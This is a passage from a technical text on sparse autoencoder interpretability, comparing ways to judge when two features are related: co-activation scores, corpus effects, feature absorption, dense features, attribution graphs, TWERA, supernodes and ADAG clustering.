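Researchers define "together" differently. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom required both features to fire on the same token. Li, Michaud and colleagues used blocks of 256 tokens. In *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) started with sentences and counted a feature as present in a paragraph, subchapter or chapter if it was present in any sentence there.

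A feature's neighbours depend on whether co-activation is counted by token or by passage. Features for "Tuesday" and "March" hardly ever fire on the same token, but they often fire in the same sentence. Counting by token tends to find features that describe different aspects of one word, while counting by passage finds features that belong to one subject.

Large windows also inflate some of the scores. If a feature fires at random on 1% of tokens, it fires at least once in 92% of 256-token blocks. Two such features that are independent have a Jaccard score of 0.005 by token and 0.86 by block, while their phi is 0 in both cases. Real features fire in bursts, so the inflation is smaller in practice, but a Jaccard cutoff that works for tokens is still not useful for choosing one for passages.

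Researchers also have to choose how strongly a feature must fire to count as active. Li, Michaud and colleagues used a threshold of 1, Clarke and colleagues used 1.5 for GPT-2 Small, and Winnicki and colleagues gave each feature its own threshold. The Golden Gate Bridge feature from the last section fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, so whether it co-occurs with the features for those landmarks depends on the threshold.

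We could also keep the strengths. If $h_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on a token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, define activation similarity as

$$\rho(i,j)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[h_ih_j]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[h_i^2]\,\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}}.$$

They use it to compare features from separately trained SAEs, but the formula works equally well inside one dictionary. Suppose two features have strengths (10, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 10) on four tokens. Both fire on two of the four tokens, so their Jaccard score is 0.5. But $\rho$ is only 0.02, because each fires strongly only where the other is silent. With strengths of (1, 10, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 10, 1), the Jaccard score is still 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.995.

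### The choice of text matters most

All of these numbers depend on the text as well as the features. Suppose two features for programming concepts never fire on prose, and each fires on half of all code passages, independently of the other. Their phi is 0 on a corpus of pure code, 0.33 on a corpus that is half code, and 0.47 on one where only a tenth of the passages are code, although the features are the same in each case. In a mixed corpus, a high phi mainly shows that both features belong to code, which supports a topic label but nothing more specific.

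Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, came across such effects while using an SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to search for surprising patterns in text. They looked for pairs of features that had dissimilar labels but shared documents far more often than chance would predict. In 5,000 texts from the Pile, a large mixed collection, features for questions and answers co-occurred with features for software because of discussions in the style of StackExchange, a major source for the Pile. Features for biography co-occurred with features for categories because Wikipedia articles list their categories. In 5,000 internet comments from CivilComments, features for offensive language co-occurred with features for race, gender and religion, but it would be a bad mistake to copy the label "offensive language" to a religion feature on that evidence.

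A small amount of text can create a pair of features that fire together. Jiang and colleagues mixed ten generated documents, including Croatian text full of emojis, into 990 documents from the Pile, and their method recovered the planted combinations.

These are only examples, and there seems to be no published measurement of how many of a feature's nearest co-activation neighbours change when the corpus does. A simple test would be to find the ten nearest neighbours of the same features on two corpora and count how many appear in both lists. Researchers already carry groupings from one dataset to another. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) recorded whether each feature fired in each sample of the SAE's own training corpus, linked the top 1% of pairs, and obtained 814 clusters of at least four features. It later used these clusters unchanged to analyse other data.

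### Direct co-occurrence and shared company

Linguists distinguish two ways that words can be related through use. Some words, such as "doctor" and "hospital", often appear in the same sentence. Others, such as "doctor" and "physician", appear together less often, because a writer usually needs only one of them, but they appear with the same words, such as "hospital", "patient" and "prescribe". *Distributional Measures as Proxies for Semantic Relatedness* describes measures of the second kind of relation, which compare the words that co-occur with each target word.

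All the scores so far measure direct co-occurrence. To compare two features by their company instead, let $c_i$ be the list of feature $i$'s phi coefficients with every third feature, and take the cosine between the lists:

$$\text{company}(i,j)=\frac{c_i\cdot c_j}{\lVert c_i\rVert\,\lVert c_j\rVert}.$$

Suppose a "doctor" feature has a phi of 0.4 with a "hospital" feature and 0.3 with a "patient" feature, while a "physician" feature has a phi of 0.3 with "hospital" and 0.4 with "patient". If "doctor" and "physician" have no other associates, their company score is 0.96, even if they never fire together.

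To judge which features could substitute for one another, it is better to compare which other features they fire with than to check whether they fire together. But this comparison also matches features for alternatives, such as "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" or "hot" and "cold", because they appear in almost identical surroundings. A category label ("days", "temperatures") can be transferred between such features, but a label naming the specific trigger can't. The comparison also requires co-activation data for every pair of features, about 134 million pairs for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

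### Why near-synonyms may not fire together

SAE training discourages features with similar meanings from firing together. Suppose the loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active feature, and an activation of length $s$ has a cosine of 0.95 with the decoder direction of the "doctor" feature. When that feature fires at the strength that minimises the error, the remaining squared error is $(1-0.95^2)s^2$, or about a tenth of $s^2$. The "physician" feature can remove at most that much, so firing it as well lowers the loss only if $\lambda$ is smaller than that. In a TopK SAE, which fixes the number of active features, firing the second synonym would leave one fewer for everything else.

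The argument is weaker for the L1 penalty, which grows with total activation strength. If two features have the same decoder direction, splitting a strength of 3 into 2 and 1 leaves the penalty unchanged. L1 therefore neither discourages nor encourages exact duplicates firing together.

Suvorikova and colleagues prove that decoder similarity and activation similarity don't constrain each other. Even with perfect reconstruction, two features can have a decoder cosine of 1 and an activation similarity of 0, or the reverse. Feature splitting is an example of the first case. In their idealised model of it, the new features all have the same decoder direction, but each fires on a separate part of the inputs that activated the original, so any two of them have an activation similarity of 0. The activation similarity between the original and a new feature is the square root of the new feature's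 share of the original's squared activation, so each of four equal parts scores 0.5. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) makes the related point that SAEs that pick their features one at a time can contain closely aligned features as long as those features don't fire on the same input.

In some trained SAEs, some related features do fire on the same inputs. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports five features in one SAE whose descriptions all concern coffee. The experimenters chose ten words for each feature that should activate it, based on its description. All five features responded to every group of words, with no clear preference for their own. In SAEs for image models, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) arranged features into a tree and found about 1,700 features in one model, and 700 in another, whose closest sibling had a Jaccard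 score above 0.5. Most features were still quite distinct. Direct co-occurrence will therefore find some near-duplicates, but a low score doesn't rule out that two features are near-duplicates.

Even features for compatible properties may not stay active together. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, put adjectives in front of nouns and checked which features were active on the noun. Some of the features for "shovel" dropped out as the description grew, even though a yellow shovel is still a shovel, and the changes in the set of active features did not match how people judge the change in concept. A TopK SAE has to drop some features in this way, because each feature that switches on pushes another one off.

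### Co-occurrence clusters in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b

Clarke and colleagues did the most detailed study of direct co-occurrence on single tokens. They used public SAEs with 768 to 49,152 features for GPT-2 Small and the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2b. They scored each pair of features by Jaccard similarity, linked every pair in a graph, and raised the minimum score for a link until no connected group had more than 200 features. The remaining groups of two or more features are the clusters. In Gemma they also had to ignore special tokens such as the start-of-text token, because so many features fired on it that the resulting links swamped the others.

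Most features were isolated, and only what Clarke and colleagues call a small fraction belonged to clusters. They describe the isolated features as independent, which is a generous reading because isolation here means only that a feature had no link above a cutoff, and the cutoff came from a rule about group size. Many pairs fired together less often than independent firing would predict, and some fired together more often.

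In wider dictionaries, features co-occurred less and formed smaller clusters, and the share of features in clusters fell before levelling off. Part of this drop is expected because the number of active features per token settled at around 30. Doubling the dictionary therefore halves the average feature's firing rate and quarters the rate at which two features would fire together by chance. However, pairs that fired together more often than chance also became less common. Clarke and colleagues suggest that a small dictionary has to combine, say, a "red" feature with a "circle" feature, while a large one can have a single feature for red circles.

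They sort the clusters they could interpret into two types. In *composition*, features combine to express something that none of them expresses alone. One Gemma cluster has features for "one of", "some of" and "all of", which fire on the word "of" in phrases about amounts. When the "some of" and "all of" features are both active, the text tends to contain a phrase in between, "many of" if the "some of" feature is stronger and "almost all of" if the "all of" feature is. Either feature's label would be wrong for the other, although "phrases about amounts" fits both.

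A GPT-2 cluster contains one feature for each day of the week and an eighth feature that links them. The eighth looks like a second "Tuesday" feature from its own top examples, but in combination with the others it marks day names that have no space in front of them. Its neighbours can therefore help show that its label is misleading, but they can't supply a better one, because the seven have different trigger labels and their common topic doesn't describe what the eighth feature does.

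The other type is *ambiguity*, where the features represent competing readings. A GPT-2 cluster for the word "how" separates degree ("how difficult this issue is") from manner and from questions ("how did you guys meet?"). Several of these features are active at once on a phrase such as "how I train you", which could be a statement or part of a question. Clarke and colleagues think this may reflect uncertainty in the model, though they didn't test that by changing the features. Ambiguity is the worse case for label transfer, because the neighbour's label describes a reading that competes with the feature's own.

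We can't tell from this work how common each type is, because the examples come from a search by eye for clusters that made sense.

Some clusters also have gaps. A cluster in Gemma fires on the number words from "two" to "ten" but not on "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier defined by a direction in the activations, to detect number words. The feature for "one" was closer to the probe's direction than any feature in the cluster, yet it rarely fired alongside the others. Clarke and colleagues suspect this is due to feature absorption. GPT-2's cluster for months also lacks a feature for May, although the dictionary contains one.

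### A parent that stops firing beside its child

A toy experiment shows how absorption removes co-occurrence. The data are artificial activations, which are sums of four true features with perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. One feature is the parent of another and is present whenever its child is, as "animal" is whenever "dog" is. The parent can also appear without the child, and the other two features occur independently. An SAE with four features of its own, an L1 penalty and separate encoder and decoder directions then learns to reconstruct the activations.

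The SAE recovers the two independent features perfectly, but its parent feature fires only when the parent is present *without* the child. When both are present, only the child feature fires, and its decoder direction is the sum of the true parent and child directions. This happens because the L1 penalty is lower when one combined feature fires instead of two separate ones, which is also why it favoured combined features for San Francisco landmarks.

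Absorption reverses the evidence from both co-activation and decoder geometry. The true parent and child are perpendicular, and the parent is active whenever the child is. The SAE's versions never fire together, but their decoder cosine is 0.71. In the Tuesday example, if the weekday feature stopped firing on Tuesdays, it would be active on 180 tokens and share none of them with the Tuesday feature. Overlap would fall from 1 to 0 and phi from 0.31 to −0.006, even though the relation between the two concepts had not changed.

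Forcing the encoder and decoder directions to be the same fixes the problem in this setting, but not when the dictionary is too small. In a version with 20 true features and an SAE with only five, two of the concepts that the SAE represents share a parent that it doesn't have enough features to represent. The features for both children absorb part of the parent's direction and fire weakly when the parent appears alone. These two features can then fire together on inputs where neither child is present. A firing threshold would remove many of these false co-activations, but it couldn't restore the true ones lost to absorption.

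The toy experiment shows that absorption can hide a parent from its child's neighbour list, but it doesn't show how often this happens in real SAEs, which are much larger and have messier activations. The gaps at "one" and "May" are at least what we would expect if absorption were hiding parents there.

### Features that fire nearly everywhere

Most SAE features are rare, but every dictionary tends to have some that fire on a large share of tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) calls a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. A feature that fires on 20% of tokens will, by chance alone, be active on about a fifth of the tokens where any other feature fires. If we rank a feature's neighbours by raw co-activation counts, or by the share of the feature's firings on which the neighbour also fires, this dense feature ranks above a related one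 that fires on 15% of them. The same happens for nearly every feature in the dictionary. If we count co-activation over 256-token blocks instead, the dense feature appears in almost every block, so its overlap score with every other feature is close to 1.

Passing on such a feature's label would be pointless at best. In a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found dense features that each promote words beginning with a particular letter. The feature for R fires on 16% of tokens. Other dense features track a token's position in its sentence or paragraph, its part of speech, or how uncertain the model's prediction is. Some seem to change their meaning from text to text. One pair switched between facts about casinos and looking for a buyer in one passage, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. A label learned from one document may not fit the same feature in the next.

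However, deleting dense features from the dictionary as training errors would be a mistake, because their density seems to come from the model's activations. Sun and colleagues trained a new SAE on the activations after removing the directions that dense features span, and hardly any dense features appeared. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, dense features appeared again.

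Phi keeps dense features off most neighbour lists, but only because it limits them to low scores with rarer features. If one feature fires on 0.2% of tokens and another on half of them, their phi can't exceed 0.045, even if the rare feature never fires without the common one.

Dense features also tend to come in opposite pairs. Most of those that fire on more than 30% of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions, so each pair effectively covers both halves of one line. Suppose the two features in a pair each fire on 40% of tokens but never on the same token. Their phi is −0.67, yet both fire somewhere in nearly every block of 256 tokens. Normalised mutual information, which *Anatomy of Post-Training* used to form its 814 clusters, measures how much knowing whether one feature fires reveals about whether the other does, so it can be high whether they tend to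 fire together or apart. Computed per token, it is 0.43 for this pair, higher than the 0.36 for the two rare features in the earlier table that fire together half the time.

Winnicki and colleagues try to filter out generic features before building a co-occurrence graph. To map the biology features in a Gemma dictionary, they ran the model on a biology textbook and on textbooks of world history and geology. They shortlisted features that were well represented in the biology text, more active there than in the other books, or concentrated in particular chapters, and then checked each one against example passages. The graph groups features by chapter and subchapter. Some of this grouping comes from the filter, because it used the chapter divisions to choose the features.

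## What does a similar place in the model's circuits say about two features?

Two features can fire on exactly the same tokens and still affect the model's output differently. To find out what a feature does, researchers trace its causes and effects inside the model, and they call a set of features linked in this way a circuit. "Causal connectivity" between two features can mean that one helps to activate the other, so there is an edge between them, but an edge alone is a poor reason to give one feature the other's label. It can also mean that the two features have similar causal profiles, because the same inputs activate both and both have the same effects.

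### Edges between features that mean different things

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They sorted the features involved into groups with related meanings and named each group by hand. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. "Capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which promote the names of capital cities. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features then both activate "say Austin" features.

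These edges seem to be real. When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features became less active and the "say a capital" features hardly changed. Inhibiting the "capital" features did the reverse. But copying labels along the edges would produce a wrong label at every step, because the "Texas" features would be labelled "Dallas" and the "say Austin" features would be labelled "Texas". A broad topic label such as "US geography" would still be correct, but only because the whole prompt is about US geography, so it would fit most pairs of features in the circuit equally well, with or without an edge.

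Edges can also be negative. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, mention a circuit in which features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. Copying a label along such an edge would give the suppressed feature a label almost opposite to its role.

Sometimes an edge joins features that deserve the same label. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each amplifying the next. Edge strength doesn't distinguish this case from Dallas and Texas, so we would have to look at what else activates the two features and what else they affect.

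Features with no edge between them can play the same role. If the prompt mentions "Oakland" instead of "Dallas", "California" features replace the "Texas" features in the circuit. Substituting these "California" features for the "Texas" features in the original prompt changes the answer to "Sacramento". The two groups represent different states, but the label "the state that contains the city" fits both.

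Whether we would find this pair by comparing profiles depends on what the profiles list. Suppose the entries are "Dallas", "Oakland", "say Austin" and "say Sacramento". Then the Texas profile is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the California profile is (0, 1, 0, 1), so their cosine is 0. If we merge the two cities into one entry and the two answers into another, both profiles become (1, 1) and their cosine is 1. Merged entries are therefore suited to labelling features by general role, while detailed entries suit more specific labels.

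### How to build an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows these edges for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it from a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder replaces all the MLPs. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for every MLP output it helps predict. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement model with a 10-million-feature transcoder predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases, which excluded tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence.

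To study one prompt, they first add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's output. They then freeze two things at the values they had on that prompt. One is the attention pattern, which determines how much each token takes from each earlier token, and the other is the set of numbers by which the model rescales its activations. After that, the replacement model matches the original exactly on the prompt, and a feature's effect on the input to any later feature is linear. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

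$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is how strongly the source is active. The weight $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the linear routes from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder direction, including routes through attention to a later token. The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate next tokens.

The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. Suppose a "Dallas" feature fires with a strength of 5 and has a weight of 0.8 to a "Texas" feature, so its edge is 4.0. Other features add 0.6, and an error term subtracts 0.1, so the total is 4.5. If the "Texas" feature's threshold is 2, it fires with a strength of 4.5. Without the "Dallas" feature, the total would be 0.5, so the "Texas" feature would not fire. Its strength would fall by 4.5, more than the edge of 4.0.

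Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They ignore the signs of the edges and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is now the table of scaled edges, the total influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I .$$

For example, if "Dallas" supplies 60% of the input to "Texas" and "Texas" supplies 50% of the input to "say Austin", that path contributes 0.30 to the influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin". The standard setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500.

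As a check, Ameisen and colleagues deleted every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how later features changed. The rank correlation between a feature's influence on a later feature and the measured change was 0.72. Part of this agreement is almost automatic, because with attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another has to match its edge. Only the indirect effects are a real test. Predictions were worse many layers after the change than a few layers after it.

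### Weights that apply to every prompt

Part of an edge doesn't depend on the prompt. It is the product of one feature's decoder direction and the other's encoder direction, which Dunefsky and colleagues used to link transcoder features. This number, the virtual weight, leaves out every route through attention. For a cross-layer transcoder, it is

$$V_{st}=\Big(\sum_{\ell_s\le \ell<\ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t .$$

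The sum is over the source's decoder vectors for the layers between the two features, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction. Virtual weights let researchers compare two features without choosing prompts.

However, many large virtual weights connect unrelated features. Millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so most pairs get some non-zero weight even if the two features never fire on the same text, an effect called interference. Ameisen and colleagues listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games and found many connections that were hard to interpret. They also compared the weights of 1,000 features with co-activation on about 150 million tokens. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together.

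Their correction multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of co-activation. They call the result target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, with more weight on the tokens where the target fires strongly. Three invented pairs show what it does:

| Pair | Virtual weight | Weighted activation of the source | TWERA |
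|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight, never active together | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate weight, sometimes active together | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Very small weight, nearly always active together | 0.05 | 12 | 0.6 |

The correction removes the first pair, as it should. For the game feature, it filtered out many unrelated concepts and kept connections to a feature for Ultimate frisbee and another that promotes the names of games. But it also ranks the third pair above the second, although the third has a tenth of the weight. Ameisen and colleagues saw many such cases in their model and concluded that TWERA depends heavily on co-activation. TWERA also handles inhibition badly, because if one feature reliably prevents another from firing, the two are never active together and their TWERA is 0, however strong the effect.

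This causal measure therefore already contains the other two signals. For two features $i$ and $j$ in the same layer of an ordinary transcoder, we can compare their lists of virtual weights to all later features. The dot product of the two lists is

$$\sum_t (d_i\cdot e_t)(d_j\cdot e_t)=d_i^{\top}\Big(\sum_t e_t e_t^{\top}\Big)d_j .$$

Comparing two features' outgoing virtual weights is the same as comparing their decoder directions under a different inner product, so features with identical decoder directions must have identical outgoing virtual weights. The causal inner product of Park, Choe and Veitch has the same form, but uses token vectors in place of encoder directions. Comparing incoming weights works the same way, using the encoder directions of the two features and the decoder directions of all earlier ones.

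TWERA then multiplies each entry of a list by how much the feature fires with the later feature. Two features that tend to fire alongside the same other features, such as "doctor" and "physician", get similar multipliers. If TWERA profiles agree with decoder cosine or with co-activation, part of the agreement comes from the formula and is not independent confirmation.

Restricting the features to a narrow subject also reduces interference, without reweighting anything. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 feed features for sums ending in 5, as do features for adding numbers ending in 7 and 8.

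The "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" features have similar effects but different causes. The effect label "promotes answers ending in 5" fits both, but they need different trigger labels. Text examples alone don't make this clear. From such examples, Ameisen and colleagues at first mistook a "6 plus 9" feature for a general "sum ends in 5" feature, because of what followed it in the text. Unlike the "6 plus 9" feature, a general feature would also receive input from "7 plus 8".

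### Supernodes

A pruned graph often contains several features that seem to play the same role. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the name "National Digital Analytics Group" is followed by "(N", and the model has to finish the acronym with "DAG". Three features fire on "Digital", each for the word in a different case or context. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features have positive edges to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into a single labelled node, which they call a supernode.

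They formed supernodes by hand from features that fired in similar contexts, promoted similar tokens or had similar edges. They also tried clustering features automatically by decoder vectors and by the graph's edges, but found that no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. They report this from experience and give no scores, so we can't tell which method came closer.

A supernode's label describes what its members do on one prompt and may be a bad general description of them. In a graph for a prompt about Michael Jordan, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode fires more strongly on the word "synergy" than on his name. This feature helps represent Jordan on that prompt, but "Michael Jordan" would be a misleading permanent label for it.

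Conversely, one effect label can fit many features that rarely appear together. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Many features promoted the word, each on only some of the prompts. A graph for any one prompt would show only a few of these features, so it couldn't show that the rest belong to the same family.

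Annotating a graph by hand can take one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, instead used a language model to sort features into supernodes based on a description of each feature, without using the graph's edges. This cost about five cents per small graph. For 97 of 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, the method found a supernode for the intermediate state or country.

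Patel and colleagues also compared these automatic groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. They asked a language model to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a given supernode. With the 50 most influential features, it succeeded 80.8% of the time for automatic groups and 66.6% for human groups. The automatic groups had an advantage in this test because the method had formed them from feature descriptions. When the test used text excerpts instead, the scores were almost equal (81.7% and 81.8%).

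Grouping by description can't help an unlabelled feature, which has no description to group by. Birardi and Paulo (2025), in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, start from activations. They usually name each feature after the token on which it fires most strongly, and they put features with the same role and name in one supernode. They test the groups by swapping one entity's features for another's. Neither method compares the features' causes and effects.

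### Grouping by causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, do make that comparison. ADAG (Automatically Describing Attribution Graphs) could in principle use dictionary features, but they tested it on single MLP neurons, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It works in six steps:

1. For each prompt, build a graph and keep the neurons that contribute more than a small share (0.5%) of the combined score of the five likeliest next tokens.
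2. For each neuron, estimate how much of its activity comes from each token of the prompt. This list is its input attribution.
3. Estimate how much the neuron adds to or subtracts from the score of each candidate next token. This list is its output contribution.
4. For each pair of neurons, take the cosine between their input lists and the cosine between their output lists. Set negative values to 0 and take the harmonic mean of the two.
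5. Average the result over the prompts whose graphs contain both neurons.
6. Divide the neurons into a chosen number of clusters.

The lists in steps 2 and 3 are estimates based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in one quantity would change another. The lists cover the whole prompt because a neuron may depend on text well before the token it fires on. Arora and colleagues tested 128 neurons from each layer and found that the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

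Write $p_c$ for the input cosine on prompt $c$ and $q_c$ for the output cosine, both with negative values set to 0. If $C_{ij}$ is the set of prompts whose graphs contain both neurons, their similarity is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c\in C_{ij}}\frac{2\,p_c\,q_c}{p_c+q_c}.$$

The harmonic mean is high only when both cosines are. Three invented pairs show how it differs from an ordinary average:

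| Pair | Input cosine | Output cosine | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different causes, same effects | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Same causes, opposite effects | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Moderately similar in both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This choice makes sense for groups that need one label covering both trigger and effect, but it is too strict if we only want to pass on an effect label. The "6 plus 9" and "7 plus 8" features would resemble the first pair, and the output cosine alone would be a better guide.

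Step 5 makes similarity depend on co-activation again. If two neurons never appear in the same graph, their similarity is 0 by definition, even if they do the same thing on different prompts. The average also isn't adjusted for how many prompts a pair shares. A pair that scores 0.95 on its only shared prompt ranks above a pair that averages 0.8 over forty prompts, although the evidence for the second pair is much stronger.

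For the last step, ADAG uses spectral clustering. Let $D$ be a diagonal matrix with the sum of each row of $S$. The algorithm forms the normalised Laplacian,

$$L=I-D^{-1/2}SD^{-1/2},$$

and takes the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. These give each neuron a short list of coordinates in which strongly similar neurons lie close together, and the k-means algorithm divides the points into clusters. Arora and colleagues chose the number of clusters by hand. A language model then writes separate descriptions of each cluster's input attribution and output contribution, so a cluster gets a trigger label as well as an effect label. For one cluster in their test on state capitals, the first description is about the word "capital" and the second about the names of capital cities.

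That test used questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?". Arora and colleagues compared several clustering methods on three measures. The first is how much cluster sizes vary relative to their average. The second is the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when neurons are much more similar to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The third is the share of pairs within clusters whose effects on the candidate tokens are all opposite in sign. These are some of the results for 64 clusters:

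| Method | Variation in size | Silhouette score | Opposing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAG's method | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| The same with an ordinary mean | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.5% |
| Ordinary mean, Laplacian not normalised | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means on the combined lists | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |

Arora and colleagues chose ADAG's method because it avoids opposing pairs and very uneven clusters. Its silhouette score is not the highest, and 0.19 is a weak separation. The score also uses the same profiles as the clustering, so a high value would show that the algorithm had found compact groups of profiles, but not that neurons in a group share a function in any other sense. Counting opposing pairs is only a slightly more independent test, because the method uses the harmonic mean to keep such pairs apart. None of the methods they compared used the neurons' output weights (their equivalent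 of decoder directions) or co-activation counts, so the results don't show that causal profiles produce better groups than those two signals.

Switching off whole clusters is a better test. On the Dallas question, the model normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Setting the "capital city first token" cluster to zero made "Texas" the top answer, with 93.4%. Switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster reduced "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Switching off a cluster that ADAG had described as suppressing southern capitals raised "Austin" to 98.4%, as expected. Removing an irrelevant cluster, such as the one for Cedar Rapids in Iowa, made almost no difference.

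The label "capital city first token" also held up on two other prompts. Without that cluster, the top answer was "California" instead of "Sacramento" on one and "Georgia" instead of "Atlanta" on the other. The model already tended to answer "Georgia" on the second prompt, so that result is weaker evidence. The clusters for particular places were less consistent, which shows that a label can describe a cluster's content accurately and still be a poor guide to how much the answer depends on it. Removing "Georgia Savannah" cut "Atlanta" to 5.5%, while removing most other clusters left it at around a third. But removing "Los Angeles California" only lowered "Sacramento" to 89.1%, compared with 93% to 95% for most other clusters.

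All of these interventions acted on a whole cluster at once. A few neurons may have produced most of the effect, so the results don't show that the label fits every member.

### Comparing features by deleting them

Gradients estimate the effect of deleting a feature. We can instead delete it, run the rest of the model and record the change in every later feature. If $u_i$ is the list of average changes after deleting feature $i$, the causal similarity of features $i$ and $j$ is the cosine between $u_i$ and $u_j$. The changes include indirect effects and the effect of a later feature dropping below its threshold and no longer firing.

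In theory, these lists could reveal feature absorption. Suppose a feature for the word "short" has absorbed part of a feature for words that start with S. It then writes both "this word is *short*" and "this word starts with S", and the two features never fire together. If a later dictionary represents these two facts separately, deleting the "short" feature changes two later features, and deleting the "starts with S" feature changes one of them. Their effect lists are (1, 1) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.71. Two features that have similar effects but never fire together are therefore candidates for absorption.

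In this idealised example, the decoder cosine is also 0.71, so deletion adds nothing to what the decoder directions already show. Deletion adds information when later layers respond much more to some directions than to others, as real layers may well do.

The result also depends on the dictionary used to measure the effects. If the later dictionary has absorbed "starts with S" in the same way, deleting the first feature changes only the later "short" feature, and deleting the second changes only the later "starts with S" feature. The lists become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the cosine falls to 0, even though the model and both original features have not changed.

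An attempt to find absorption this way in Gemma-2-2b, using two Gemma Scope SAEs, did not work. Most of the strongest single effects linked features with plausibly related meanings, but the cosines between whole lists of effects did not reliably indicate absorption. The cosines didn't split into a high group and a low group, and pairs that looked like absorption appeared at both ends of the range.

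Some high-scoring pairs seemed unrelated. Others had not fired together in data from about a million prompts, but did so on a suitable prompt. Pairs of single-word features also produce false positives. A "Barack" feature and an "Obama" feature never fire on the same token, but they have similar effects because both words refer to the same person. The topic label "Barack Obama" could be passed from one to the other, but the pair is not a case of absorption.

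### Most pairs never appear in the same graph

Attribution graphs cover very few features. At the standard pruning level, the graph for one of Ameisen and colleagues' acronym prompts has 55 nodes. A thousand graphs of that size could contain at most 55,000 different features, about half a percent of a dictionary of 10 million. The real number would be lower, because common features appear in many graphs and some nodes are tokens or error terms. The share of feature pairs that appear together in a graph is smaller still. Rare, unlabelled features are among the least likely to have a causal profile.

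Researchers also tend to choose prompts that suit the method. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. In the state-capitals test, every prompt asks the same kind of question. Two neurons could have the same profile on all of these prompts but behave differently in a recipe or a contract, so a shared label is reliable only for that kind of question.

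Pruning creates gaps in the profiles. If one feature falls just above the cutoff and a near-copy falls just below it, only the first appears in the graph, although their effects are almost equal. A missing feature may have been active with a small effect on the output, or it may have been inactive. Anyone who compares profiles has to distinguish these two cases rather than fill both with zeros.

Linear edges also don't fully describe what happens when a feature changes. In the earlier example, deleting the "Dallas" feature reduced the "Texas" feature's activity by more than the weight of the edge between them. But switching a feature off often affected the output too little to change the model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues had to set the feature to a negative multiple of its original value. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of each mechanism.

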